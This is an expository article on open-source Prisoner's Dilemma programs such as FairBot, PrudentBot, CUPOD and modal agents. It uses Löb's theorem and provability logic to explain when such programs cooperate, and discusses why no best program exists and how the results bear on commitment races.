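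However, a FairBot that uses a false theory loses some of its protection against exploitation. Suppose FairBot uses PA+¬Con(PA), and its opponent cooperates if and only if there is a proof in PA that 0 = 1. FairBot's theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that such a proof exists and the opponent will cooperate. FairBot then cooperates. But if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so the opponent defects and FairBot gets 0. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it isn't sound, and FairBot needs soundness here to avoid being exploited.

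If every program has to finish, the proof system only needs to be consistent. PA can prove each step of a finished calculation, and therefore which move the program made. Any theory that includes PA can prove this too, and if the theory is consistent, it can't also prove that the program made the other move. LaVictoire's announcement, which describes a FairBot with a length limit, requires only a consistent proof system.

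### Why the outcome isn't mutual defection

Mutual defection can look just as consistent with FairBot's rule as mutual cooperation. If there were no proof that either program cooperates, both would defect, as the rule requires. The 2014 paper notes that both outcomes seem plausible at first.

A FairBot's move depends on whether a proof exists, and the five-line proof shows that one does. If two programs instead copied each other's moves, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit their rules, and nothing would decide between them. *A primer on provability logic* states a general result that explains this difference. When the definition of each statement in a set mentions the others only inside boxes, that is, only through what is provable about them, PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. The FairBots' rules, "A if and only if □B" and "B if and only if □A", have this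 form, so they can't have cooperation as one solution and defection as another.

The argument for mutual cooperation doesn't work for defection, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, but never looks for a proof that its opponent defects. To repeat the argument for defection, PA would have to prove that if there is a proof that the second FairBot defects, then the first one defects. The first defects if there is no proof that the second cooperates. If PA is consistent, a proof that the second defects rules out a proof that it cooperates. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't complete this step.

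### Programs that defect only on a proof of defection

The program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", reverses the rule. It defects if it proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose two CUPODs play each other. Let X be the statement that the first defects and Y the statement that the second defects. Their code gives □X → Y and □Y → X, which is line 1 of the FairBot proof with different letters. The same steps lead to □(X and Y) → (X and Y), and Löb's theorem gives "X and Y", so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

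Critch and colleagues prove both results for programs with limited searches. If the search limit k is large enough, two CUPODs defect and two DUPOCs cooperate. Many readers expect the opposite, because CUPOD seems nicer. It never exploits its opponent, since it defects only after proving that the opponent defects too. But it cooperates whenever it finds no such proof, so it can be exploited. Against DefectBot, a CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters finds none, cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

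Critch and colleagues suggest that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they open their records to each other, each may come to expect the other to defect, and that expectation could lead both to do so. Critch and colleagues therefore advise organisations that are about to reveal their inner workings to first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will. The analogy depends on organisations drawing conclusions the way these programs do. Two people who would each defect only if certain that the other would defect might well keep cooperating, since neither is likely to reason using Löb's theorem.

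The paper also covers programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Löb's theorem again implies that two CIMCICs cooperate, because a proof that both cooperate also gives a proof of the conditional, which leads each to cooperate. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC, and it is unexploitable because if it cooperates and the conditional is true, its opponent also cooperates. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and it defects against both itself and CUPOD.

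| Program | What it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | If it doesn't | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot (DUPOC) | The opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperate |
| Slepnev's 2010 program | Both make the same move | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperate |
| CIMCIC | If it cooperates, so does the opponent | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperate |
| CUPOD | The opponent defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defect |
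| DIMCID | If it cooperates, the opponent defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defect |

In each row, two copies of the program both make the move it makes when it finds a proof, never the default move.

Similar results hold for programs that choose at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the search is long enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

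When FairBot plays CUPOD and both search for proofs without limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. This follows from Gödel's second theorem. To cooperate, FairBot needs a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which means a proof that PA doesn't prove a certain statement. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so if PA proved that even one statement was unprovable, it would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if PA is consistent. FairBot therefore defects because it can't prove that CUPOD cooperates, even though CUPOD does. To defect, CUPOD needs a proof that FairBot defects, which again means a proof that PA doesn't prove something, so it finds none and cooperates.

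Critch and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens with limited searches, and leave this as an open problem. A theory can sometimes prove that a limited search will fail, for example through a proof that covers every text the search would check. Settling the question would require showing that one program's search fails and that the other program can't prove this within its own limit.

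## PrudentBot, modal agents and the search for a best program

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, a program that came out of MIRI's April 2013 workshop, defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. No program does best against every opponent, even if the choice is limited to programs that decide only by proof, so a player's best choice of program still depends on what the other player submits.

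### The April 2013 workshop

The workshop, MIRI's second on probability and reflection, produced three projects, including the work on cooperation. Six people wrote it up: Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the 2014 publication, only Fallenstein and Yudkowsky gave MIRI as their affiliation. LaVictoire was at the technology company Quixey, Herreshoff at Google, Barasz at a firm called Nilcons, and Christiano at the University of California at Berkeley.

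LaVictoire had already designed a program called Masquerade, which had almost all the properties the group wanted but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. According to his June 2013 announcement of the preprint of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff wrote software to calculate the outcome of a match. The software, written in Haskell, works from a short logical description of each program, so it doesn't have to search through proofs. The participants soon called such matches "modal combat".

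The fullest version of the paper is dated 23 January 2014. LaVictoire and colleagues also published a shorter version that year, which covers FairBot and PrudentBot but not the search for a best program.

### Why defect against CooperateBot?

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that counting this in FairBot's favour treats CooperateBot too much like a person. The paper gives the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out, and who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make its host ill enough to need a hospital, where it might start an outbreak. Cold viruses very rarely do this. With suitable payoffs, the person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that plays the part of CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean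 going out and infecting friends to repay the virus for not mutating, and hardly anyone would feel obliged to do that.

The paper calls the example facetious but uses it to make the general point that the world doesn't come divided into agents and everything else. Anything that doesn't respond to predictions of one's behaviour can look like a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. LaVictoire writes in his announcement that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

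They also give two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense, because it would no longer be a CooperateBot. And if the host cared about viruses as much as about friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the case for defection applies only to opponents that would cooperate anyway, and only if the payoffs already include any concern for their welfare.

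### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if it finds both of these proofs, and otherwise defects:

1. a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
2. a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first test is the same as FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The second rules out opponents that cooperate unconditionally. CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot too, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

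The second test needs PA+1 because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove but PA+1 has as an axiom.

If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot and PrudentBot itself would fail the second one, since each defects against DefectBot only because it fails to find a proof. The modified program would therefore defect against FairBot and its own copies.

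With PA+1, both pass. PA can prove that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and therefore that the second test succeeds. PrudentBot's move against FairBot then depends only on the first test, so, as with two FairBots, each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

The second test could also use a stronger theory, PA+n for some larger n. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs and doesn't make it less safe, because its safety comes from the first test.

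Two PrudentBots may fail to cooperate if they use theories of different strength. In the comments on LaVictoire's announcement, Prudent(a, b) stands for a version that uses PA+a for the first test and PA+b for the second. Two versions cooperate if and only if the theory each uses for its second test can prove the consistency of the theory the other uses for its first. Prudent(0, 1) and Prudent(1, 2) therefore defect against each other, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. Prudent(0, 100) cooperates with both Prudent(0, 1) and Prudent(99, 1000). The owners of two PrudentBots don't have to use the same source code, but they can miss out on cooperation by choosing incompatible theories. Two FairBots cooperate even when their theories differ in strength.

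### Modal agents and fixed points

FairBot and PrudentBot both belong to a class of programs that the workshop authors called modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent's moves are provable. These can be moves against the agent itself or against other, simpler modal agents. Writing X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z", X is a modal agent if PA proves, for every opponent Z, that

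X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where ↔ means "if and only if", Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents that X consults, and φ is a formula in which every statement about Z's moves lies inside a box. For the two main examples, the formulas are

FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot)

PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

The symbol ¬ stands for "not" and ⊥ for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. The last box therefore means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then Z defects against DefectBot". Equivalently, PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

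An agent that consults no third party has rank 0. Any other agent has a higher rank than the agents it consults. FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1, because it consults DefectBot. CooperateBot, whose formula is always true, and DefectBot, whose formula is always false, are also modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because modal agents treat any two opponents alike if PA proves they behave the same way.

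When two modal agents meet, substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives an equation in which a statement depends on what is provable about that same statement. For a FairBot playing itself, the equation is P ↔ □P. The modal fixed-point theorem says that if every P on the right-hand side is inside a box, the equation has a solution, called a fixed point, that doesn't mention P. The solution of P ↔ □P is "true", so FairBot cooperates with itself. Arbital's introductory article *Modal combat* gives □⊥ as the solution for FairBot against DefectBot, so FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA were inconsistent.

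All solutions are equivalent, as they were for two FairBots, so the two agents' formulas alone determine the outcome of the match. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a computer can always find the solution. This may take a very long time in the worst case, because deciding what is provable in this logic is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. But the formulas for these agents are short, and Barasz and Herreshoff's software was fast enough to check every example in the paper.

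### Working out a match level by level

One can also work out such a match by hand, using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement can hold at some levels and fail at others, and □P holds at level n exactly when P holds at every lower level.

Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement holds there, even □⊥. Level 0 therefore stands for a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Level 1 stands for one in which PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and the higher levels continue the pattern. PA proves a statement about a match if it holds at every level, and PA+n proves it if it holds at every level from n upward. In reality, PA and all the theories PA+n are presumably consistent, so the actual outcome is the one that occurs at all sufficiently high levels.

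In every match between modal agents, the moves eventually stop changing as the levels rise, and *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why. If P fails at some level, □P fails at every higher level, so a boxed statement can change from true to false once and never change back. A modal agent's formula combines a finite number of boxed statements, so the agent's move can change only a finite number of times.

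FairBot against DefectBot is the simplest case. FairBot cooperates at level n if DefectBot cooperates at every lower level. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so FairBot cooperates. It defects at every higher level, because DefectBot defected at level 0.

When FairBot plays PrudentBot, both cooperate at level 0. Suppose that both cooperate at every level below n. Then FairBot cooperates at level n, and PrudentBot's first test succeeds. The second test covers only levels where PA is consistent, which excludes level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. It requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot at each level from 1 to n − 1, which FairBot does. So PrudentBot also cooperates at level n, and by induction both cooperate at every level.

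When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the first test succeeds at every level. At level 0 the second test succeeds automatically, so PrudentBot cooperates. At level 1 the only level below is level 0, which the second test doesn't apply to, so PrudentBot cooperates again. From level 2 on, the second test also covers level 1, where PA is consistent and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the test fails and PrudentBot defects.

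| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

Each row gives the moves of the program named first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

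The same method shows what goes wrong when the second test uses PA alone. The test then also covers level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so FairBot fails it. As a result, the modified PrudentBot defects from level 1 on, and FairBot defects from level 2 on.

PrudentBot can make a similar mistake. A reader of *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so its formula has two boxes instead of one. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. But it cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2. PrudentBot's second test checks level 1, so the program fails it, and the match ends in mutual defection. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for its second test would skip level 1 and cooperate. This illustrates the remark about stronger theories, since PrudentBot could safely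 have cooperated but PA+1 can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot.

### Why PrudentBot has to consult a third party

Testing the opponent against DefectBot is "hacky", according to readers of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post about proving cooperation with diagrams of levels like these. One of them argues that PrudentBot's choice should depend on whether the opponent would defect if PrudentBot itself defected, and that DefectBot is irrelevant to this.

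However, a modal agent can't do what PrudentBot does without some third party. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that if a modal agent of rank 0 achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. The argument is short. Call the agent X:

1. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. If PA proves this, X cooperates with FairBot at every level, so FairBot also cooperates with X at every level.
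3. CooperateBot cooperates with X at every level too.
4. X has rank 0, so it takes into account only the opponent's moves against X. These are the same for FairBot and CooperateBot, so X makes the same move against both.

FairBot and CooperateBot differ only in what they would do against some other program, and X never checks that. It makes no difference if X's formula also refers to X's own move, because we can always rewrite the formula without those references.

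Readers have run into this limit several times. In the comments on LaVictoire's announcement, one reader proposed a program that defects if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that both programs will make the same move. It can't be exploited, cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot, without using a third party. By the theorem, it can't also cooperate with FairBot. At level 0 this program defects while FairBot cooperates, so from level 1 on both defect, and each gets a payoff of 1.

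Its inventor suggested that FairBot was to blame. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, so defecting against it would be correct. FairBot therefore defects against a program for making the correct move in a situation that never arises. This account is accurate, but the program still gets 1 against FairBot, while PrudentBot gets 2.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* later proposed a PrudentBot that considers two hypothetical cases, one with a proof that it cooperates and one with a proof that it defects. It cooperates if the opponent would match its move in both. This seems closer to the intended idea than a test against DefectBot, but the paper found that even assuming PA's consistency wasn't enough to prove that the program would cooperate with FairBot.

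### Three obstacles to a best program

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, which raises the question of whether another program improves on PrudentBot, and whether there is a best program. If all programs are allowed, no program is best. For any program X, a player could submit one that defects against X and cooperates with everything else, and X would then do worse than almost any alternative. In the early 1990s, Luca Anderlini and David Canning published related impossibility results for programs with access to each other's code.

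An opponent like this needs to recognise X's text. Modal agents can't do that because they respond only to behaviour, so there was some hope of finding a best program among them. The workshop paper identifies three obstacles.

TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1. If two modal agents X and Y ever behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Any modal agent can thus meet an opponent that punishes it for how it plays against another agent.

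The other two obstacles also rule out a weaker standard, which requires only that a best program always make the right move in the match it is playing, even if opponents punish it for moves it makes elsewhere. PrudentBot arguably met this standard against TrollBot, given that TrollBot was going to defect.

JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot applies the same test, so the two behave identically against every opponent, but their code differs. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text therefore gets JustBot to cooperate, and scores 3 by defecting against it. The right move is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, but no modal agent can do this, because modal agents treat programs with the same behaviour alike.

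**WaitFairBot.** This is a family of programs, one for each whole number K. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defines them by the formula

WaitFairBotₖ(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ and □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBotₖ)),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. In terms of levels, WaitFairBot defects at every level from 0 to K. At any higher level n, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at each level from K to n − 1. It is thus a FairBot that starts late.

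The paper states without a full proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. Levels make the reason fairly clear. Any such agent X defects against DefectBot from some level N on. If K is at least N, WaitFairBot always defects below level K, both against X and against every third party that X might consult. At level K, X therefore has the same information about WaitFairBot as it would have about DefectBot, so it defects. Since K is the first level at which WaitFairBot requires cooperation, WaitFairBot then defects at every later level.

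PrudentBot starts to defect against DefectBot at level 1, so it fails against WaitFairBot with K = 1. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+2 would cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but would fail against the one with K = 2. With a stronger theory, an agent can wait longer before deciding that its opponent is a DefectBot. But it has to decide at some level, and there is always a WaitFairBot that starts to cooperate only after that level.

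A reader of the announcement found another obstacle, a program called UnfairBot that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. At level 0 every boxed statement holds, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. That move would have to be cooperation to get FairBot to cooperate, but defection to get UnfairBot to cooperate.

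These results don't prove that every useful definition of a best program will fail. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* leaves open whether some definition fits the authors' intuitions about correct decisions while ruling something out. It also suggests a broader class of programs that could use statements about all agents. Such a program might cooperate if it could prove that its opponent was unexploitable and would cooperate with it. This class might avoid some of these obstacles, but LaVictoire warned that it could well introduce new ones.

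The lack of a best program matters for commitment races. If one program did at least as well as any other against every opponent, both players could submit it without considering each other. Neither could gain by choosing first, because the other would submit the same program anyway. Without such a program, Row's best choice depends on Column's. Against JustBot, Row wants a program that cooperates only with FairBot, and against TrollBot, one that cooperates with DefectBot. Each player therefore has a reason to find out what the other will submit, and may have a reason to influence that choice by fixing its own program first.

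But the obstacles show only that opponents can punish a program, and doing so may not benefit them. A player who committed to TrollBot first and announced the choice would do badly, because Row could reply with a program that cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and defects against everything else. TrollBot would cooperate with that program, so Row would get 3 and TrollBot's owner would get 0.

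### Is PrudentBot good enough?

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to the three obstacles by suggesting that PrudentBot may be good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet. PrudentBot does well against opponents that don't respond to predictions at all, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and against those that respond to them sensibly, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. The paper says that nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. It presents a formal version of this argument as desirable but doesn't have one.

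A reader's comment on LaVictoire's 2013 announcement provides a good test, because its opponents seem less contrived than TrollBot. They form a family of programs that the reader called pseudo tit-for-tat. Number 0 is CooperateBot. Number 1 simulates its opponent playing against number 0 and copies the opponent's move. Number 2 does the same with number 1, and so on. Each simulation leads to a lower number, so the simulations always end at CooperateBot.

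PrudentBot defects against number 0, CooperateBot, and gets 3. Number 1 copies this defection, so PrudentBot can't prove that number 1 will cooperate, and defects against it. Number 2 copies that defection, and so on, so PrudentBot gets 1 against every member of the family except number 0. FairBot cooperates with number 0, so number 1 cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates with number 1, and the same happens with every later member.

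The reader pointed out that an agent could get cooperation from all the high numbers by accepting a loss against one low number. For example, it could defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with all the others. Number 1 would copy the defection and the agent would get 0 against it, but number 2 and everything above would cooperate. With the payoffs used here, the three approaches compare as follows:

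| Opponent | PrudentBot | FairBot | Defect only against number 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 0 (CooperateBot) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Number 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Number 2 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table shows that PrudentBot doesn't dominate FairBot, although Arbital states that it does. The number 1 program isn't a modal agent, since it runs its opponent instead of looking for a proof. But a modal agent can do nearly the same thing by cooperating if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against PrudentBot, so FairBot again gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 1.

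A commenter replied that the family was another case of the TrollBot obstacle, in which an opponent punishes a program for playing correctly against someone else. The commenter thought CooperateBots occur naturally, and defended defecting against the whole family unless the higher numbers were more common than CooperateBots. With the payoffs above, this is the right threshold for choosing between PrudentBot and FairBot. If a fraction p of these opponents are CooperateBots, PrudentBot averages 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, while FairBot always gets 2, so PrudentBot does better only if p is more than one half.

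The reader wasn't fully persuaded. A program that meets number 629 might be inside a simulation run by number 630, and its move would then decide what number 630 does in a real game. Whether it should cooperate depends on how often programs meet number 629 itself and how often they are only part of a simulation. Another reader extended the point to any program that bases its move on how the opponent treats some other program, and concluded that the ratio is an empirical question.

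The example weakens the authors' reply considerably. TrollBot rewards cooperation with DefectBot, which few people would want to encourage. The pseudo tit-for-tat programs judge an opponent by how it treats a harmless program, and people often judge each other similarly, so such programs could plausibly arise. The virus example doesn't cover them, because people don't decide whether to trust someone by how that person treats a virus.

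Some readers hoped that evolution would show which opponents are likely, if programs reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. One reader argued that TrollBots would almost disappear from nearly any varied population, and that PrudentBot would do better than FairBot wherever CooperateBots were present. Another argued that populations of FairBots or PrudentBots would be unstable. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 like everyone else, so CooperateBots can build up by chance until DefectBots arrive to exploit them. PrudentBots would prevent this by defecting against CooperateBots, but a FairBot does as well among PrudentBots as a PrudentBot does, so FairBots could slowly replace them. A population of CliqueBots doesn't have this problem, since any program with a different text gets at most 1 from them. Neither reader supported the argument with a simulation, and the result would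 probably depend on which new programs appeared and how often.

Later comments on this work are more pessimistic about finding a best program. One commenter on Arbital's article concluded that the evidence points away from any deeply useful kind of optimality in modal combat. This commenter had moved on to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, because they can do more than provability logic. A commenter on *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* also favoured logical inductors and doubted that modal combat was worth developing further, citing problems like those in the post. One problem in the post is that some simple games have no Nash equilibrium when the players submit modal agents.

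## Why provable cooperation seemed to make racing unnecessary

A player can lack a best program and still have no reason to hurry. What matters in a commitment race is whether an agent gains by binding itself first, and the results on FairBot and PrudentBot suggest that in the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't. The argument has four premises:

1. A conditional commitment to cooperate is safe, because FairBot and PrudentBot never cooperate with a program that defects against them.
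2. An unconditional commitment to defect gains nothing against such a program.
3. The players don't have to agree on a shared program beforehand.
4. Neither agent has to reason or commit first, and each does better if the other can understand it.

If all this is true, a player loses nothing by taking its time. The argument is a later interpretation of the 2013 workshop's theorems, and some of its premises depend more on the Prisoner's Dilemma than on proofs.

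### Four programs against each other

The table shows what the program on the left gets against the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot never does worse here than DefectBot, FairBot or CooperateBot, and it gets a point more than DefectBot against FairBot and against itself. If these were the only programs, a player could submit PrudentBot and would gain nothing by learning the other player's choice first.

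With more programs, DefectBot sometimes scores higher than PrudentBot. For example, UnfairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. It therefore cooperates with DefectBot, which gets 3, but defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1. However, UnfairBot gets 0 against DefectBot, so few players would want to submit it.

### Committing to cooperate is safe

CooperateBot gets 0 against two of the four programs. FairBot and PrudentBot never get less than 1 against any of the four, and 1 is also the most that DefectBot can guarantee. If PA is sound, FairBot and PrudentBot get at least 1 against every possible opponent, so a player who switches from DefectBot to PrudentBot does no worse in the worst case. A player who commits to copying the opponent's move is also guaranteed at least 1, but has to wait for that move, while FairBot and PrudentBot do not.

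LaVictoire acknowledged in the comments on his announcement that PrudentBot sometimes ends up in mutual defection when it could have had mutual cooperation, and sometimes cooperates when it could have exploited its opponent. He thought this happened only against complicated programs that nobody would realistically submit, though the pseudo tit-for-tat family gives some reason to doubt that. Either way, PrudentBot gets a payoff of at least 1.

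### Committing to defect gains nothing

A reader asked LaVictoire where he would start if he had to defeat PrudentBot. He replied that he wouldn't try, because the best he could do against it was mutual cooperation. No opponent can do better than that against any unexploitable program. An opponent gets 3 only by defecting while the program cooperates, which an unexploitable program never does. The most an opponent can get is 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and committing earlier or more publicly doesn't change those limits.

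This assumes that players care about their own scores and not about beating each other. Another reader pointed out that a program with many copies could defeat PrudentBot by defecting against it. Suppose six copies of some program and three PrudentBots play a round-robin tournament. If everyone cooperates, each program scores 16. If the six cooperate among themselves but defect against the PrudentBots, each of the six scores 13 and each PrudentBot scores 10. The six win the tournament, but each scores three points less than if everyone had cooperated.

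Committing to defect doesn't help a player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma either, because the other player would have defected anyway. The game never had the kind of race that Chicken has, so proof search didn't remove one. Proof search gives both players a way to get 2 instead of 1.

### The players don't need a shared program

FairBot and PrudentBot each score 2 against themselves and against each other, so one player can submit FairBot and the other PrudentBot without any loss. Critch and colleagues also stress that their results don't depend on the programming language. Two players who both want equal cooperation therefore don't have to agree on the exact text of a program first, as they would with CliqueBot.

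Entrants in real tournaments don't necessarily take advantage of this. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) recalls taking part in a tournament for readable programs connected with the prediction-market site Manifold. Many entrants' programs looked for a particular string that meant "I will cooperate with you", then cooperated if they found it and defected if they didn't.

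This is a weaker test than CliqueBot's, because any program can include the string and then defect. It also works only between entrants who have heard of the same string. Filan doubts that the strategy makes sense on reflection, but he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation on its opponent's code. The theorems show that sufficiently powerful programs can cooperate without prior agreement, but the tournament suggests that people still look for something to agree on when proofs take too much computation.

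### Neither program has to go first

Game theorists call two choices simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when making their own, whatever the clock says. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, which a LessWrong user named StrivingForLegibility posted in January 2024, extends this idea to programs that read each other. Two decisions, A and B, can be related in four ways:

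- neither can depend on the other;
- B can depend on A;
- A can depend on B;
- each can depend on the other, which makes a loop.

Two programs that simulate each other loop forever. Proof search with a length limit always finishes, but its result can be odd. The post's example is ContrarianBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. When two ContrarianBots play each other, their searches fail because a proof of cooperation would make them defect. They therefore cooperate, even though their proof system can't prove it.

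The post describes the loop between two FairBots as stable, because a proof that both cooperate leads both to cooperate. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that neither goes first in logical time. In Chicken, by contrast, a program that always goes straight is ahead of one that predicts its move.

DefectBot is ahead of PrudentBot in this sense, since its move depends on nothing, but it still gets a payoff of only 1. So a program gains nothing by going first in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

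*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* also notes that there are usually several stable loops, and recommends telling a program which outcomes to look for, in order of preference. Any two given modal agents have only one possible outcome, but their designers choose what the agents search for. CUPOD, which the post calls RaifBot, searches for a proof of defection, so two copies defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both designers would rather have their agents search for mutual cooperation. In Chicken or a bargaining game, each designer may prefer a different outcome, and then it could matter who chooses first.

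### Being understood helps

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only with programs they can prove will cooperate with them, so a program designed to cooperate should be easy to understand. CUPOD cooperates with FairBot but gets a payoff of 0, because FairBot can't prove that CUPOD will cooperate.

One reader of LaVictoire's announcement suggested that when the search fails, a program should perhaps cooperate with very long opponents, because a program that only defects has little need for complicated code. Another reader objected that anyone could write a defecting program and obscure its code. LaVictoire agreed that cooperating with such programs would only encourage people to write defecting programs that are impossible to analyse.

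A reader worried that this meant defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. LaVictoire answered with ToughButFairBot, a program that looks alternately for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that its opponent defects, using stronger and stronger theories. Weaker programs generally can't work out what ToughButFairBot will do. But it acts as soon as it finds a proof, so FairBot and PrudentBot can predict its move against them and cooperate with it. LaVictoire's rule was to defect against opponents that keep a program from working out how they will respond to it. An opponent can be as sophisticated as it likes under this rule, provided its move in the match is easy to prove.

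Readers also suggested ways for an agent to make itself easier to understand. For example, it could put a proof of its own cooperation at the start of its source code, so that opponents would only have to check the proof. Finding the proof might take a long time, but the agent would need to find it only once and could then show it to every opponent.

In the commitment races that Kokotajlo describes, thinking about the other agent can hurt an agent because it may discover a commitment that it has to yield to. In the program games, thinking about the opponent is useful. A FairBot that stops searching for a proof too early defects and gets 1, while one that finds the proof gets 2. If PrudentBot discovers that its opponent is DefectBot, it defects, as it would have done without looking. But these programs are already fixed when they start to search. Whether their owners should hurry is a separate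 question, which matters once the owners no longer submit their programs at the same time.

### What the 2013 authors claimed

The workshop's theorems establish that a program can cooperate conditionally without being exploited, and that the two programs don't need identical source code. Defecting against such a program therefore gains nothing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes no claim about who should commit first. It does ask whether the results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answers "no, not yet".

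The main limitation is that the setup is artificial. The programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with limited proof searches might need impossibly long computations. The paper sees no direct implications for people, whose ability to read each other is only faintly similar to reading source code. Governments and companies might be a closer match, but according to the paper, applying the results to them wouldn't be straightforward either. The paper claims to show that a better approach to decision theory is possible, but doesn't claim that this approach is practical.

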